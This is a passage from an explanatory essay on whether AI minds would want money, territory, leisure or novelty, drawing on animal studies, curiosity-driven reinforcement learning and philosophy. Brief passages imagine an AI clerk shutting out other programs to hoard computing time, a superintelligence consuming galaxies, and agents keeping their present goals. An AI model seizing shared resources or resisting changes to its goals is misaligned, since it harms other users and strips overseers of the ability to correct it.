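| NN | 42% and 64% | 5.0 and 12.8 |
| AG | 51% and 50% | 6.1 and 9.0 |

All three monkeys got more apple once each token bought two pieces, but a monkey that handed out its tokens at random would have too. FL and NN also shifted their spending toward apple, which is better evidence that they responded to the price. AG did not, and may have been ignoring prices altogether. The researchers later dropped AG from the study because it had stopped responding.

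Five monkeys then took part in experiments with gambles. One experimenter showed a single piece of apple and added a second piece half the time. The other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys chose the experimenter who sometimes added a piece in 71% of trades. In another experiment, both experimenters always gave one piece, but one of them showed two pieces first. The monkeys avoided that experimenter in 79% of trades.

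Chen and colleagues attributed these choices to loss aversion, the tendency for losses to affect an animal more than equal gains. The psychologist Alan Silberberg and colleagues disputed this in 2008, arguing that the monkeys were avoiding delay. Taking a piece of apple away before handing over the dish presumably takes extra time, but this explanation seems to fit the last experiment better than the one before it, in which both experimenters changed what was in their dishes equally often. The dispute is about how the monkeys judged offers of food, and it doesn't affect the evidence that two of them responded to prices.

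The experiments could not show whether capuchins would save. A session ended only when the monkey had spent all 12 tokens, and the next session brought a new supply, so the monkeys had no chance or reason to save any. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the monkeys would go on wanting tokens that no longer bought anything, which would be the best evidence of a final want for money. Everything the monkeys did is consistent with wanting tokens as a means to get apple. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* (Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos, 2008), a later study by the same team that also used token exchange, examined the tendency to value something one owns more than an equally attractive thing one doesn't. A capuchin that felt this way about the tokens themselves would be reluctant to spend them.

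### Pigeons and rats as workers

Psychologists often reward laboratory animals with food after a certain number of responses. In *Labor-supply behavior I*, Kagel, Battalio and Green (2010) point out that B. F. Skinner noted the resemblance to piecework in 1953. They treated pigeons' responses as labor and used economists' labor-leisure model to predict how much the birds would work.

In *Consumption-Leisure Tradeoffs in Pigeons* (Green, Kagel and Battalio, 1987), pigeons pecked a key and received food after an unpredictable number of pecks. The researchers then halved the length of each food delivery and added some free food. If a pigeon had been earning 100 four-second deliveries, pecking at the same rate would now earn it 100 two-second deliveries, and 200 seconds of free feeding would make up the difference. If it pecked more slowly, it would eat less than before.

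The pigeons slowed down and ate less, as the model predicts. They cut back most when the wage was low, meaning that each delivery took more pecks to earn. Kool and Botvinick later found the same kind of trade-off in people.

Leisure in the pigeon experiment means time not spent pecking. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path for the evaluation and pursuit of brain stimulation reward* uses the word similarly for rats, giving grooming, exploring and resting as examples. An experimenter who counts only pecks cannot tell whether a pigeon wanted rest or preferred some other activity.

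*When is it Worth Working?*, a neuroscientist's account of experiments on rats, describes how they responded when the reward for work changed and nothing offset the change. The rats lived in cages where they could get water only by sorting images into two classes on a computer. They earned a drop for each correct answer and were right about 80% of the time. Every few weeks the experimenters changed the size of the drops. The rats did the most trials when the drops were small and very few when the drops were very large, the opposite of what would be expected if larger rewards simply made them keener.

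Free food explains why the pigeons worked less when their reward for work fell, while the rats worked more. It made up for what the pigeons lost, but a rat whose reward fell had to work more or go thirsty.

The rats drank up to three times as much when water was easy to earn, so thirst doesn't fully explain their behavior. If they had wanted only to keep the water in their bodies at a safe level, they would have drunk the same amount however much work it took. They met their needs when water was hard to earn, and when it was easy they both drank more and worked less. The neuroscientist's mathematical model accounts for this with two adjustable quantities for each rat: the amount of water at which it has had enough, and how much it dislikes the work.

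### Working for food that is free

Many animals will work for food they could have for nothing, which suggests that they don't dislike all work. Researchers call this habit contrafreeloading. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, reported that pigeons pecked a disk for grain, and rats pressed a lever for pellets, while the same food was freely available. He concluded that producing food can be its own reward. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots* lists many other species found to do this, including mink, giraffes, grizzly bears and chimpanzees.

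An animal may be willing to work for some of its food without preferring to. Rothkoff, Feng and Byosiere (2024), in *Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*, tested 38 pet dogs at home. At each of ten meals, the owners put half of the food on an open tray and hid the other half in a mat of fleece strips. The dogs sometimes went to the mat while the tray still had food, but as a group they did not prefer the mat. These results may still overstate the dogs' interest in working, because the researchers counted sniffing the mat as interacting with it.

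Cats are the best-known exception. In *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*, Delgado, Han and Bain (2021) offered 17 pet cats equal amounts of food on a tray and in a puzzle that they had to empty with their paws. None ate more from the puzzle than from the tray. The researchers classed four cats as willing to work, five as weakly willing and eight as freeloaders. In an earlier laboratory study, all six cats finished the free food before working, but the experimenters had kept them below their normal weight, and hungry animals are less likely to work for food when they can get it free. The pet cats were not underfed, so hunger cannot be the whole explanation.

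Parrots differ in whether they prefer to work for food when the same food is free. In *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found no overall preference, though half of the birds strongly preferred to work. Rothkoff and colleagues' table of species lists the kea, a New Zealand parrot, among those that prefer to work. But in *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, kea worked for food identical to the free food slightly less often than chance, though they worked readily for something better. Rats also work for something better. In *Training Rats Using Water Rewards Without Water Restriction*, 13 rats with unlimited sour water still did 84% as many trials for plain water as they did when they had no other water. The better reward can explain this kind of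 work, so only work for identical food is evidence that an animal likes the work.

The leading explanation for contrafreeloading is that animals work to gather information. In the wild, an easy source of food may run out, so an animal benefits from knowing about others. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* mentions a test of this idea in gerbils. When the food was hidden, they preferred the source that was harder to reach, but when they could see the food in both places, they chose the easier one. The explanation also fits the finding that laying hens contrafreeload less than their wild relatives, the red jungle fowl, because generations of hens have had reliable food. It fits cats less well, because in the wild they sometimes leave a meal to hunt.

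Captive animals may also work because they are bored. Animals deprived of sensory stimulation are more likely to work for food they could get free, while hunger and harder tasks make this less likely. So whether an animal avoids work seems to depend on what the work offers besides food or water. Neuringer's rats pressed a lever for food even with free food beside them, but the rats that sorted images stopped when they had free water. The image task was difficult and apparently offered them nothing besides water.

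### Shared ancestry and similar problems

Two species can share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor, or because each evolved it separately in response to a similar problem. Biologists call the second process convergent evolution. Life that began on another planet would have no ancestors in common with us, so it could resemble us only through convergent evolution.

Chen and colleagues favor the explanation that humans and capuchins inherited loss aversion from their last common ancestor, which the researchers estimate lived about 40 million years ago. Their monkeys had never faced such gambles before, so they had not learned the bias from experience, and a mental system shared by close relatives probably has a single origin. Rats and pigeons, our much more distant relatives, also choose less of something when it becomes harder to get, but they show different biases when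 choosing between gambles. This pattern would make sense if loss aversion arose among primates. But the argument compares only two primate species, and the experiments on rats and pigeons were simpler.

Sensible responses to prices are weak evidence for either explanation. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1962 that many kinds of random behavior would also pass the usual tests of rational buying, because a budget limits what anyone can buy. Two species can therefore both respond sensibly to prices without sharing any mental mechanism for it, which is why AG's behavior was so hard to interpret.

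Territory provides better evidence of convergence. Sunbirds in Africa and hummingbirds in the Americas independently evolved to feed on nectar, and species in both groups fight over flowers. However, they are all birds, so both groups may have inherited a general tendency to defend resources and then applied it to flowers.

Insects are a more demanding comparison because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. The biologist Thomas Whitham studied aphids that live on poplar leaves, as the College of the Holy Cross describes. The females settled on the largest leaves first, and those nearest the base of the main vein produced the most young. They fought over these places by kicking each other, sometimes to the death. When a good position became vacant, another female took it. Females on crowded large leaves did about as well on average as those with smaller leaves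 to themselves, so someone looking only at the averages could have concluded that the aphids had spread out peacefully.

Aphids fight for good places to live, though they have tiny nervous systems and presumably no idea of ownership. This makes it likely that animals repeatedly evolve to defend space wherever good places are scarce and can be held. It doesn't show that aphids want territory for its own sake or feel anything about it.

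The evidence about work covers a narrower range of animals. Siamese fighting fish contrafreeload, meaning they work for food even when free food is available, so the habit is not limited to birds and mammals. *When is it Worth Working?* suggests repeating the wage experiment with bees, where a hive's decision to work might differ from a single bee's, and with cephalopods such as octopuses. Octopuses would be especially informative because they evolved large brains independently of vertebrates. The laboratory has no plans to run these experiments because its grant application failed.

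The capuchins in these experiments used money only because humans taught them to, so their trading is neither an inherited habit nor an example of convergent evolution. But they share our ability to learn that one object can be exchanged for another, and that ability could have come from a common ancestor or evolved separately in each lineage.

### What carries over to minds that never evolved

Natural selection shaped all animals, so comparing them cannot control for its effects. Aphids and humans are very different, but both descend from creatures that survived long enough to reproduce, and both need food. Studying animals therefore cannot show what a mind without that history or need would want.

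The sunbird calculation could still apply to such a mind, because it requires only a need for something scarce, rivals who take some of it, and some effort to keep them away. If the AI clerk needed computing time that other programs kept using up, it could compare what it was losing with the effort of shutting them out, and it might sensibly stop defending its share when there was plenty for everyone. But the sunbird calculation starts from a need for 13 kilocalories a day, and the clerk has no such need unless its designers or its task supply one. If it could always use more computing time, it would be more like the nesting birds, and might become more possessive when computing time was plentiful.

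The capuchins learned to use tokens without any tradition of money. They needed goods they wanted and sellers who reliably accepted the tokens. An artificial clerk in that position could presumably learn to value money too.

The case that other minds would want leisure is weaker. In the model of the thirsty rats, dislike of work does not depend on the need for water. An artificial worker might have no dislike of work, in which case it would keep working until it had as much as it could use. If contrafreeloading is a way of gathering information, a mind in an uncertain environment could even have a reason to work without pay.

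## Boredom and curiosity in animals and in built learning agents

Boredom may be one reason captive animals work for food they could get for free, and people often want time off to escape a tedious job. If only animal brains get bored, an artificial clerk could do the same task forever without wanting a change. But if every mind that learns needs something like boredom, even a mind from another planet would sometimes want to do something else.

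### What boredom does in people

Most current theories treat boredom as a signal that a person's attention would be better directed elsewhere. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, argue that it moves people to take up a new goal when the current one is no longer worthwhile. *Boredom and curiosity* compares boredom to hunger, because a bored person will look for almost any source of information, and compares curiosity to an appetite for something in particular.

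Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, make the idea more precise by extending the opportunity-cost account of effort to boredom. They write the full value of an action as Q + VOI. Q is the reward a person expects from the action, given what they know now. VOI, the value of information, is the extra reward they can expect later because of what they learn from the action. Someone who has mastered a task has little left to learn from it, so its VOI falls, while the VOI of neglected tasks may rise. Agrawal and colleagues propose that boredom tracks the value of exploring these alternatives.

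In experiments that Geana and others reported in 2016, people guessed which number from 0 to 100 would come next. In one version, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so people could learn to guess better. In another, every number was equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. In the third, people saw the answer before they guessed. People reported more boredom when they were learning less. When they could switch between versions, they spent the most time on the clustered numbers, even though they would have earned more by staying with the version that showed them the answers.

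Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, compare boredom to the body's control of its temperature. They propose that people try to keep their mental engagement within a certain range and get bored when a task is too easy or too hard to keep it there. In one experiment they cite, people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won or lost every round. Those who felt very much or very little in control were the most bored. The range can also shift with experience, and someone who comes to expect too much engagement may be bored most of the time.

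These theories of boredom make similar predictions about people but not about other minds. If humans need mental engagement the way they need warmth, a mind without that need would have no reason to get bored. If boredom tracks the value of learning, any mind with something useful left to learn would also have a reason to track that value, whether or not it felt anything.

### Mink in bare cages

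Some older evidence suggests that monotony bothers animals. Burn's *Bestial boredom* describes rats that pressed levers for flashes of light, which rats normally avoid, and pressed more the longer they had been in the dark. Other rats ate only their favorite food for three days and then chose one they liked less, even if they associated it with having been sick. *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025) describes macaques that mastered a button-pressing task and later made consistent errors, apparently to bring on a 30-minute break. The errors do not prove boredom, since an animal might also stop because it is full or tired.

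Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, designed a test to distinguish boredom from apathy and from a loss of the capacity for pleasure. An apathetic animal should show little interest in anything, and an animal that can no longer feel pleasure should show little interest in things it normally likes. A bored animal should be unusually interested in everything, including things it would normally avoid.

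The subjects were 29 mink on a research farm in Michigan. For about seven months, 16 of them had lived in bare wire cages measuring 75 by 60 centimeters, each with a nest box. The other 13 had the same kind of cage, plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and objects such as rubber dog toys. These 13 got new objects every month.

Meagher and Mason presented ten stimuli on or near the cages, one at a time, and watched each mink for five minutes. Four were meant to be unpleasant: a puff of air, the silhouette of an eagle, bobcat urine and the glove used to handle the mink. Another four, including a plastic bottle and a scented candle, had no obvious meaning for a mink. The last two were a moving toothbrush, which mink like to chase, and, for males only, the feces of a female.

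The mink from bare cages were quicker to touch all three kinds of stimulus. They also spent more time looking at and touching them, though when the researchers analyzed the three kinds separately, this difference was statistically reliable only for the meaningless objects. In separate tests they ate more treats, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons.

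Several other explanations fit the results less well:

- Fear should have made the mink from bare cages slower to approach, and they showed no more signs of fear than the others.
- Hunger might explain the treats, but both groups ate about the same share of their ordinary food.
- Stress can make an animal's reward system more sensitive. That would explain more interest in a toothbrush but not in a handling glove.

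Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the mink in the better cages may have been used to novelty, because they had been getting new objects for months. Meagher, Campbell and Mason (2017), in *Boredom-like states in mink and their behavioural correlates*, warn that this kind of habituation could affect such tests. They repeated the experiment with 20 males. Those from bare cages again spent more time touching the stimuli, but were no quicker to approach and ate no more treats. Most of the males had just spent ten days with regular access to females, which could have relieved any boredom in both groups.

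In *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink reflect states that are rapidly reduced* (2021), Polanco, Meagher and Mason tested how 30 male mink responded to stimuli after seven months in nearly bare cages. They then moved half of the mink to better cages and retested all 30, typically six days later. The mink that had moved now spent less time touching the stimuli. The extra interest seen in bare cages therefore seems to be a passing state rather than a lasting change in temperament, though a few days among new objects might also make novelty less striking. In the combined data on 79 mink from all three studies, those in barer housing consistently spent more time touching and looking at the stimuli. Lying awake, which had looked like a sign of boredom in the first two studies, was no longer associated with interest in the stimuli.

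### Rewarding an agent for surprise

Programmers can build a similar interest in novelty into a learning agent by giving it an intrinsic reward, a training signal that the agent generates for itself. In the simplest version, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

r = (observation − prediction)²

Suppose an idle AI clerk can watch one of three screens each minute. The first shows a short repeating pattern, the second a longer one and the third random static. The numbers below are invented. Each is the clerk's average error during one minute of watching.

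| Screen | 1st minute | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pattern | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long pattern | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Static | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If the clerk could foresee the reward for its next minute at each screen and had only the two patterns to choose from, it would watch the short one first, for a reward of 8. Another minute there would bring only 4, so it would switch to the long pattern for 6, stay a second minute for 4.5, and then return to the short one for 4. The clerk seems to tire of each screen as it becomes familiar, although nobody has programmed it to be bored.

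Once the static is available, the clerk watches each pattern for one minute and then switches to the static, which offers 5 when the patterns offer 4 and 4.5. The clerk never leaves the static, because nothing it learns helps it predict the next frame. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

The usual solution is to reward the clerk for learning progress, the fall in its error, instead of the error itself:

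r = error before watching − error after watching

Now the static gives no reward, since 5 − 5 = 0. The first minute with the short pattern gives a reward of 8 − 4 = 4, and the second gives 2. A third would give only 1, so the clerk switches to the long pattern, which gives 1.5 a minute. After four minutes it can predict that pattern perfectly, so it returns to the short one. A real agent could not foresee these rewards. It would have to try the static for a while and average its errors, because otherwise a few lucky guesses would look like progress. It might also give up too soon on a subject that is hard at first and only later becomes easier.

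Agrawal and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber (1991) and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others (2007) with formalizing the idea that a task loses its value once it has been mastered. Like an agent rewarded for learning progress, Geana's human participants preferred numbers they could learn about to purely random ones.

*Computational Curiosity* (2015), a draft book, reviews early models that measured how stimulating an observation was and converted the result into a level of curiosity. Some were explicitly designed to avoid boredom. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) used prediction error as a reward for an agent playing video games. The agent predicted only features of the scene that its own actions could affect, so that noise such as leaves blowing in the background would earn no reward. This would not help with a noisy television that the agent could control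 with a remote, because its actions would then change the picture.

*From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022) reports that this agent learned to play Super Mario Bros and the shooting game VizDoom directly from the images on the screen, even without a score as a reward. But the intrinsic reward could vanish during training, leaving the agent no incentive to explore. A later method trained several predictors at once and rewarded the agent where they disagreed. This copes better with noise, because predictors that have all seen plenty of static should settle on the same average guess. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) describes an agent with a component called boredom, which reduced the value of information the agent already knew well.

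According to *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), AI agents still mostly learn from demonstrations, engineered rewards and task-specific training. The paper's own agents, called Eko, explored because of the text they were given. Each Eko is an ordinary coding assistant, such as Claude Code, connected to a body on a simulated island. In the main runs, a text file described the agent as curious and easily bored, and a program told it to continue whenever it stopped, but nobody gave it a task. Thirteen agents spent 30 hours each on the island, building towers and testing how high they could throw blocks.

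The agents kept written notes, and afterward they generally did better than newcomers at tasks such as building a tall tower. When the researchers deleted the notes about a technique, performance fell on the task that needed it. So an agent can learn something useful by exploring, even if it gets no intrinsic reward at the time. But the main runs are poor evidence that the underlying model is curious, because the agents were told in the file that they were, and an assistant that follows instructions well would then act curious.

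### Exploring by calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a very capable mind would need neither curiosity nor boredom. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that an agent has to investigate things to succeed, but say it doesn't have to delight in discovery to do so. It could estimate how useful a piece of information would be and seek it out when the benefit is large enough.

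A planning clerk would treat the three screens differently from the clerks with intrinsic rewards. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the long pattern shows when the office printer will be free. Knowing this would save it one minute on every remaining job, and learning the pattern takes four minutes. With 20 jobs left, the expected saving is 0.5 × 20 = 10 minutes, so the clerk should watch. With six jobs left, the expected saving is only three minutes, so it should keep working. If the short pattern is only decoration, the planning clerk never looks at it, although both clerks with intrinsic rewards chose it first.

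One objection is that curiosity often proves useful in ways nobody could have calculated. Someone might dig up an odd patch of earth for no reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could learn from such cases that odd things are sometimes worth investigating, and adopt a policy of checking them when that takes little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is a very good guide. People enjoy stories about Thor's thunderbolts, but the much more useful mathematics of lightning bores many students.

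In a standard textbook problem, an agent faces many levers that give different rewards and doesn't have time to try them all. It should sample some of them, then pull the best one it found until time runs out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake and eat those forever. It might know that a human would find this boring, but it would have no reason to care.

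Such a mind also would not choose to give itself a love of novelty. People open car doors in order to go somewhere, and would gain nothing from a drug that made opening them delightful. They might even drive less well if they kept stopping to open the doors. Similarly, enjoying investigation would only distract an agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by calculation, but they are not certain. Training that rewards exploration could give an AI its own instincts about what to investigate, and language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that these instincts would not closely match human curiosity. They add that an AI with a curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.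 That seems less likely if the AI values discovery for its own sake, because it could expect to make fewer of the discoveries it values after the change. Their own argument that agents have reason to keep their present goals would then favor keeping the drive.

### Shortcuts for a limited mind

The planning clerk's calculation was easy because the example supplied every number. Agrawal and colleagues note that calculating the exact value of information is usually intractable. An agent would have to consider everything it might learn, how each discovery would change its later choices, and what it might then learn from those choices. A mind with limited computing power therefore needs an approximation.

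One common approximation, the Upper Confidence Bound rule, adds a bonus to each option's average reward based only on how often the agent has made each choice. The bonus is √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the total number of choices so far and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has chosen that option. Suppose an agent has chosen one task 90 times and another 10 times. The bonuses are 0.32 for the familiar task and 0.96 for the other. If the agent then did the familiar task another 900 times, that task's bonus would fall to 0.12, while the neglected task's bonus would rise to 1.18. This works much like boredom, because the neglected task's bonus keeps growing until the agent switches to it. The agent always switches eventually, but it takes longer if the familiar task gives much higher rewards.

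Even a mind with unlimited computing power could behave this way if its surroundings kept changing. Agrawal and colleagues give an example with two levers. One always gives a reward of 1. The other's reward starts at 0 and is equally likely to rise or fall by 1 each round. After two rounds, the second lever has a one-in-four chance of giving 2, and otherwise it gives less than the first. If the agent checks it and keeps whichever lever is better, it can expect to gain at least 0.25 in every later round. After four rounds, the expected gain is at least 0.44. Checking loses a reward of 1 on average, so it eventually becomes worthwhile if enough rounds remain. The agent should therefore keep checking from time to time. The cheesecake eater can stop exploring for good only because the best recipe never changes.

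A limited mind in a changing world therefore needs something that serves the function of boredom. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they claim that many mechanisms could serve that function. A shortcut should make mistakes that an exact calculation would not. The Upper Confidence Bound rule, for example, keeps returning to an option that has nothing left to teach, because it counts how often the agent chose each option and not what the agent learned. Human boredom also leads to mistakes. In another of Geana's experiments, people found their current task more boring when they expected an interesting one later, even though they could not switch early. An exact planner would have ignored the later task until it became available.

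### The feeling of boredom

The function of boredom is to move an agent on when it has more to gain elsewhere. The Upper Confidence Bound rule does this, and there is no reason to think it feels anything, so the function doesn't require the unpleasant feeling that people report. In people, that feeling can persist after it has stopped being useful. Burn points out that boredom can help an animal only if the animal can act on it, and that prisoners, who often can't, describe it as a major torment.

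The mink experiments measured the function of boredom, and Meagher and Mason say they cannot be certain whether the animals' experience resembles that of bored humans. In *Does 'playtime' reduce stimulus-seeking and other boredom-like behaviour in laboratory ferrets?*, Burn, Raffle and Bizley found that ferrets explored unpleasant and meaningless objects more when they had not had extra playtime on the previous days. But the observer knew which ferrets had played, and the researchers note that some signs of boredom could also come from excitement, frustration or pain. The best reason to think a caged mink feels bored is its similarity to us. According to Burn, most of the brain systems that control wakefulness, and that probably contribute to boredom, are much alike across mammals, birds and reptiles.

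That argument doesn't extend to software. A language model that avoids tedious tasks may be copying people who complain about them, and a learning agent that leaves a familiar screen may only be following its reward formula. An AI clerk with the function of boredom but not the feeling might switch to another task once it had nothing left to learn from the first, but an employer who kept it on the same task would not be making it suffer.

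## Whether wanting requires a living body

Some philosophers argue that an AI could not want anything or feel bored, because it is not alive. If they are right, offering it land or a day off would be pointless.

### The argument from self-maintenance

The argument has five steps:

1. A living thing must keep making and repairing its own parts, or it dies.
2. Some conditions help it do this and others hinder it, so things can be good or bad for it.
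3. Its wants track these conditions and move it toward the good ones.
4. A machine that doesn't maintain itself has nothing at stake.
5. So the machine wants nothing.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. The philosopher Hans Jonas had already connected life with wanting in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). According to *Lived experience and cognitive science*, Jonas thought every organism has an early form of concern for its own survival and a desire for whatever promotes its well-being. His ideas influence most current work in the enactive school, which explains minds through the activity of living bodies.

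The same paper objects that Jonas was reading human experience into simple organisms. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct his case. Jonas held that natural science leaves purposes out of its explanations as a matter of method, which does not prove that they don't exist. He also thought that anyone who denies that purposes exist contradicts themselves, presumably because denying something is a purposeful act. But this second point shows only that people have purposes, and an amoeba might still have none.

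*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) applies the argument to language models. Heylighen writes that a dried-up river does nothing to refill itself, but a thirsty animal looks for water and a plant grows deeper roots. Even a single cell has a membrane that lets in food and keeps out toxins. Evolution later added what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal signals that act in place of natural selection and ahead of it. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it.

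Heylighen argues that a language model, unlike a living body, doesn't produce its own parts. Its need for electricity plays no role in its decisions, because the staff and equipment of a data center keep the power on. If the power failed, the model would stop. A model also doesn't change when it writes that a message has made it anxious. Another user would get the same answers as before, and deleting the conversation would remove every trace of the reported anxiety.

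Some of these points are weaker than others. Language agents have a memory, so an unpleasant exchange could affect what they do later. A patient on a ventilator also depends on staff and equipment to survive, but still wants things. Heylighen could reply that the patient's cells still make and repair themselves. But then self-production is what matters, and who maintains the power supply is irrelevant.

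Heylighen's conclusion is also milder than the claim that machines want nothing. He defines values as systematic preferences and accepts that language models acquire preferences from human text and feedback. He thinks they lack a drive of their own, and with it any experience of things as good or bad for them. Under the action theory of desire, a stable preference that guides behavior could already be a want.

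### Needs, cares and logic

In *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2018) argued that people care about things because they have needs, and adopt goals only in relation to those needs. Computers have no needs, so in her view they have no real goals and cannot care. Besides needs such as food and warmth, she stressed the psychological needs described by theorists such as Abraham Maslow. In *Robot says*, an essay adapted from the lecture, she described AI systems as things "for which nothing matters". People often asked her whether robots would take over society, and she answered that "they certainly won't want to" (The New York Times, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*, 2025). Harvey (2024) similarly regards today's AI systems as tools with no motivations of their own, and concludes that any danger of a takeover may come entirely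 from the people using them.

The philosophy blog Conscious Entities replied that Boden doesn't explain why computers could never have motives. It also pointed out that a machine could do harm without caring about anything. For example, a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force everyone else off the road.

The biologist and philosopher Daniel McShea has a different reason for doubting that computers want things. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he argues that wants are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one. In *Teleology*, on his website, he imagines a purely logical being that sees a bear charging at it. The being can work out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but it doesn't care, so it does nothing.

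McShea takes this argument from David Hume. It shows that a mind needs something besides inference in order to act, but not that computers lack it. A chess program aims to win because its programmers built that aim into the way it scores positions, not because it deduced the aim from logic alone.

McShea proposes that every goal-directed thing moves inside a larger field that steers it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the sound coming from a ship. The sound reaches almost everywhere the torpedo goes, so the torpedo can start from many places and recover from its errors. McShea suggests that a human want is a similar field in the brain, which steers smaller and faster thoughts. Someone who wants to mail a letter may stop to pick up the newspaper, take a phone call and drive around a closed road, and still reach the post office.

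McShea's *Recent Research* calls the application to human wants speculative. McShea thinks ordinary software could in principle simulate the arrangement, though special hardware might work better. If he is right, present computers may be the wrong kind of machine for wanting, but a machine would not have to be alive to want something, just as a torpedo homes in on a ship without gaining anything by reaching it.

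### A robot that looks for its charger

A battery-powered robot that looks for its charger seems to have a need and to act on it. Around 1950, Grey Walter built two such robots, mechanical "tortoises" named Elmer and Elsie, which broke off whatever they were doing every so often to recharge. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, used them to distinguish three senses of metabolism:

- In the weakest sense, a thing metabolizes if it depends on energy to exist. Any running program qualifies.
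- In a stronger sense, it must have its own supply of energy and spend it on its activities. The tortoises qualify.
- In the biologist's sense, it must also use energy to build and maintain its own body. The tortoises don't qualify.

Boden was asking what counts as life. Whether wanting requires metabolism in the biologist's sense is a separate question. A robot tortoise with a flat battery can start again after a year on a shelf, while a starved animal cannot. But being able to stop and restart does not rule out life, since, as Boden notes, we don't call a frozen spore dead if it could resume its metabolism.

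Readers of Conscious Entities disagreed about whether a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner wants electricity. One thought its search for a power outlet was exactly analogous to human hunger. Another thought the Roomba was only a clever arrangement of switches, which wants electricity no more than a lamp wants to give light. *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, avoids the dispute by speaking of "wantlike" behavior, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider part of steering the world successfully, even in amoebas and thermostats.

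In *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*, Meincke (2018) accepts that living agents differ from existing robots in important ways, but argues that we cannot infer from the agents we know that every possible agent needs a metabolism. That inference seems to be the main weakness of the argument from self-maintenance, because even if every want in nature arose to serve a need, it would not follow that only things with needs can have wants.

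A plant maintains itself, and drought is bad for it, but few people think it wants rain. So self-maintenance may not be enough for wanting.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a simulation in which something like a need arises without a living body. Small controllers, each with twenty adjustable numbers, took turns steering a simulated body around a dish. Each controller had a limited time to live, which ran down twenty times more slowly near food. When that time ran out, a mutated copy of a surviving controller took over the same body. No controller received a reward or an instruction to find food.

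In one version of Shkolnikov's experiment, an outdated signal guided the body poorly to the food, but the share of time it spent near food still rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. When Shkolnikov swapped the food sensor's left and right, controllers that were still evolving adapted, while a frozen controller steered the body away from the food. In an easier version, the winning controllers did not use their sensors and pushed constantly backward, which happened to keep the body just close enough to the food.

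These controllers last longer if they stay near food, but they don't build or repair anything. Someone who thinks wanting requires a living body could object that the food is only a number in a program, and that no controller could detect how long it had left. The second objection is not decisive, because a bacterium that swims toward food presumably doesn't know that it could die.

### Reward as a return to balance

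In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, made reward depend on the agent's internal state instead. Each internal quantity, such as temperature, has an ideal level called a set point. The agent's drive, D, is the distance between its current state and the set points. Its reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

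reward = D before − D after

Suppose the AI clerk has a robot body that works best with a charge of 10 and a warmth of 10, on arbitrary scales. If D is ordinary straight-line distance, then:

D = √((10 − charge)² + (10 − warmth)²)

| Charge and warmth at the start | What the clerk gets | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 4 units of charge | 5 and 3 | 2 |
| 6 and 7 | 3 units of warmth | 5 and 4 | 1 |
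| 6 and 10 | 4 units of charge | 4 and 0 | 4 |
| 10 and 10 | 4 units of charge | 0 and 4 | −4 |

The same four units of charge are worth 2 to the clerk when it is cold, 4 when it is warm, and a negative amount when it is already fully charged. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, note that food likewise gives a negative reward to an animal that has already eaten enough.

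Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this reward over time also keeps itself as close as possible to its set points, as long as it gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the clerk starts with a drive of 5. Going straight to the set point gives a reward of 5. Letting the drive rise to 9 first gives −4 and then 9, which also adds up to 5, so if later rewards counted equally, the clerk would have no reason to avoid the dangerous detour. If each step counts for only 90% as much as the one before, the detour gives −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1, which is less than the 5 from the direct route.

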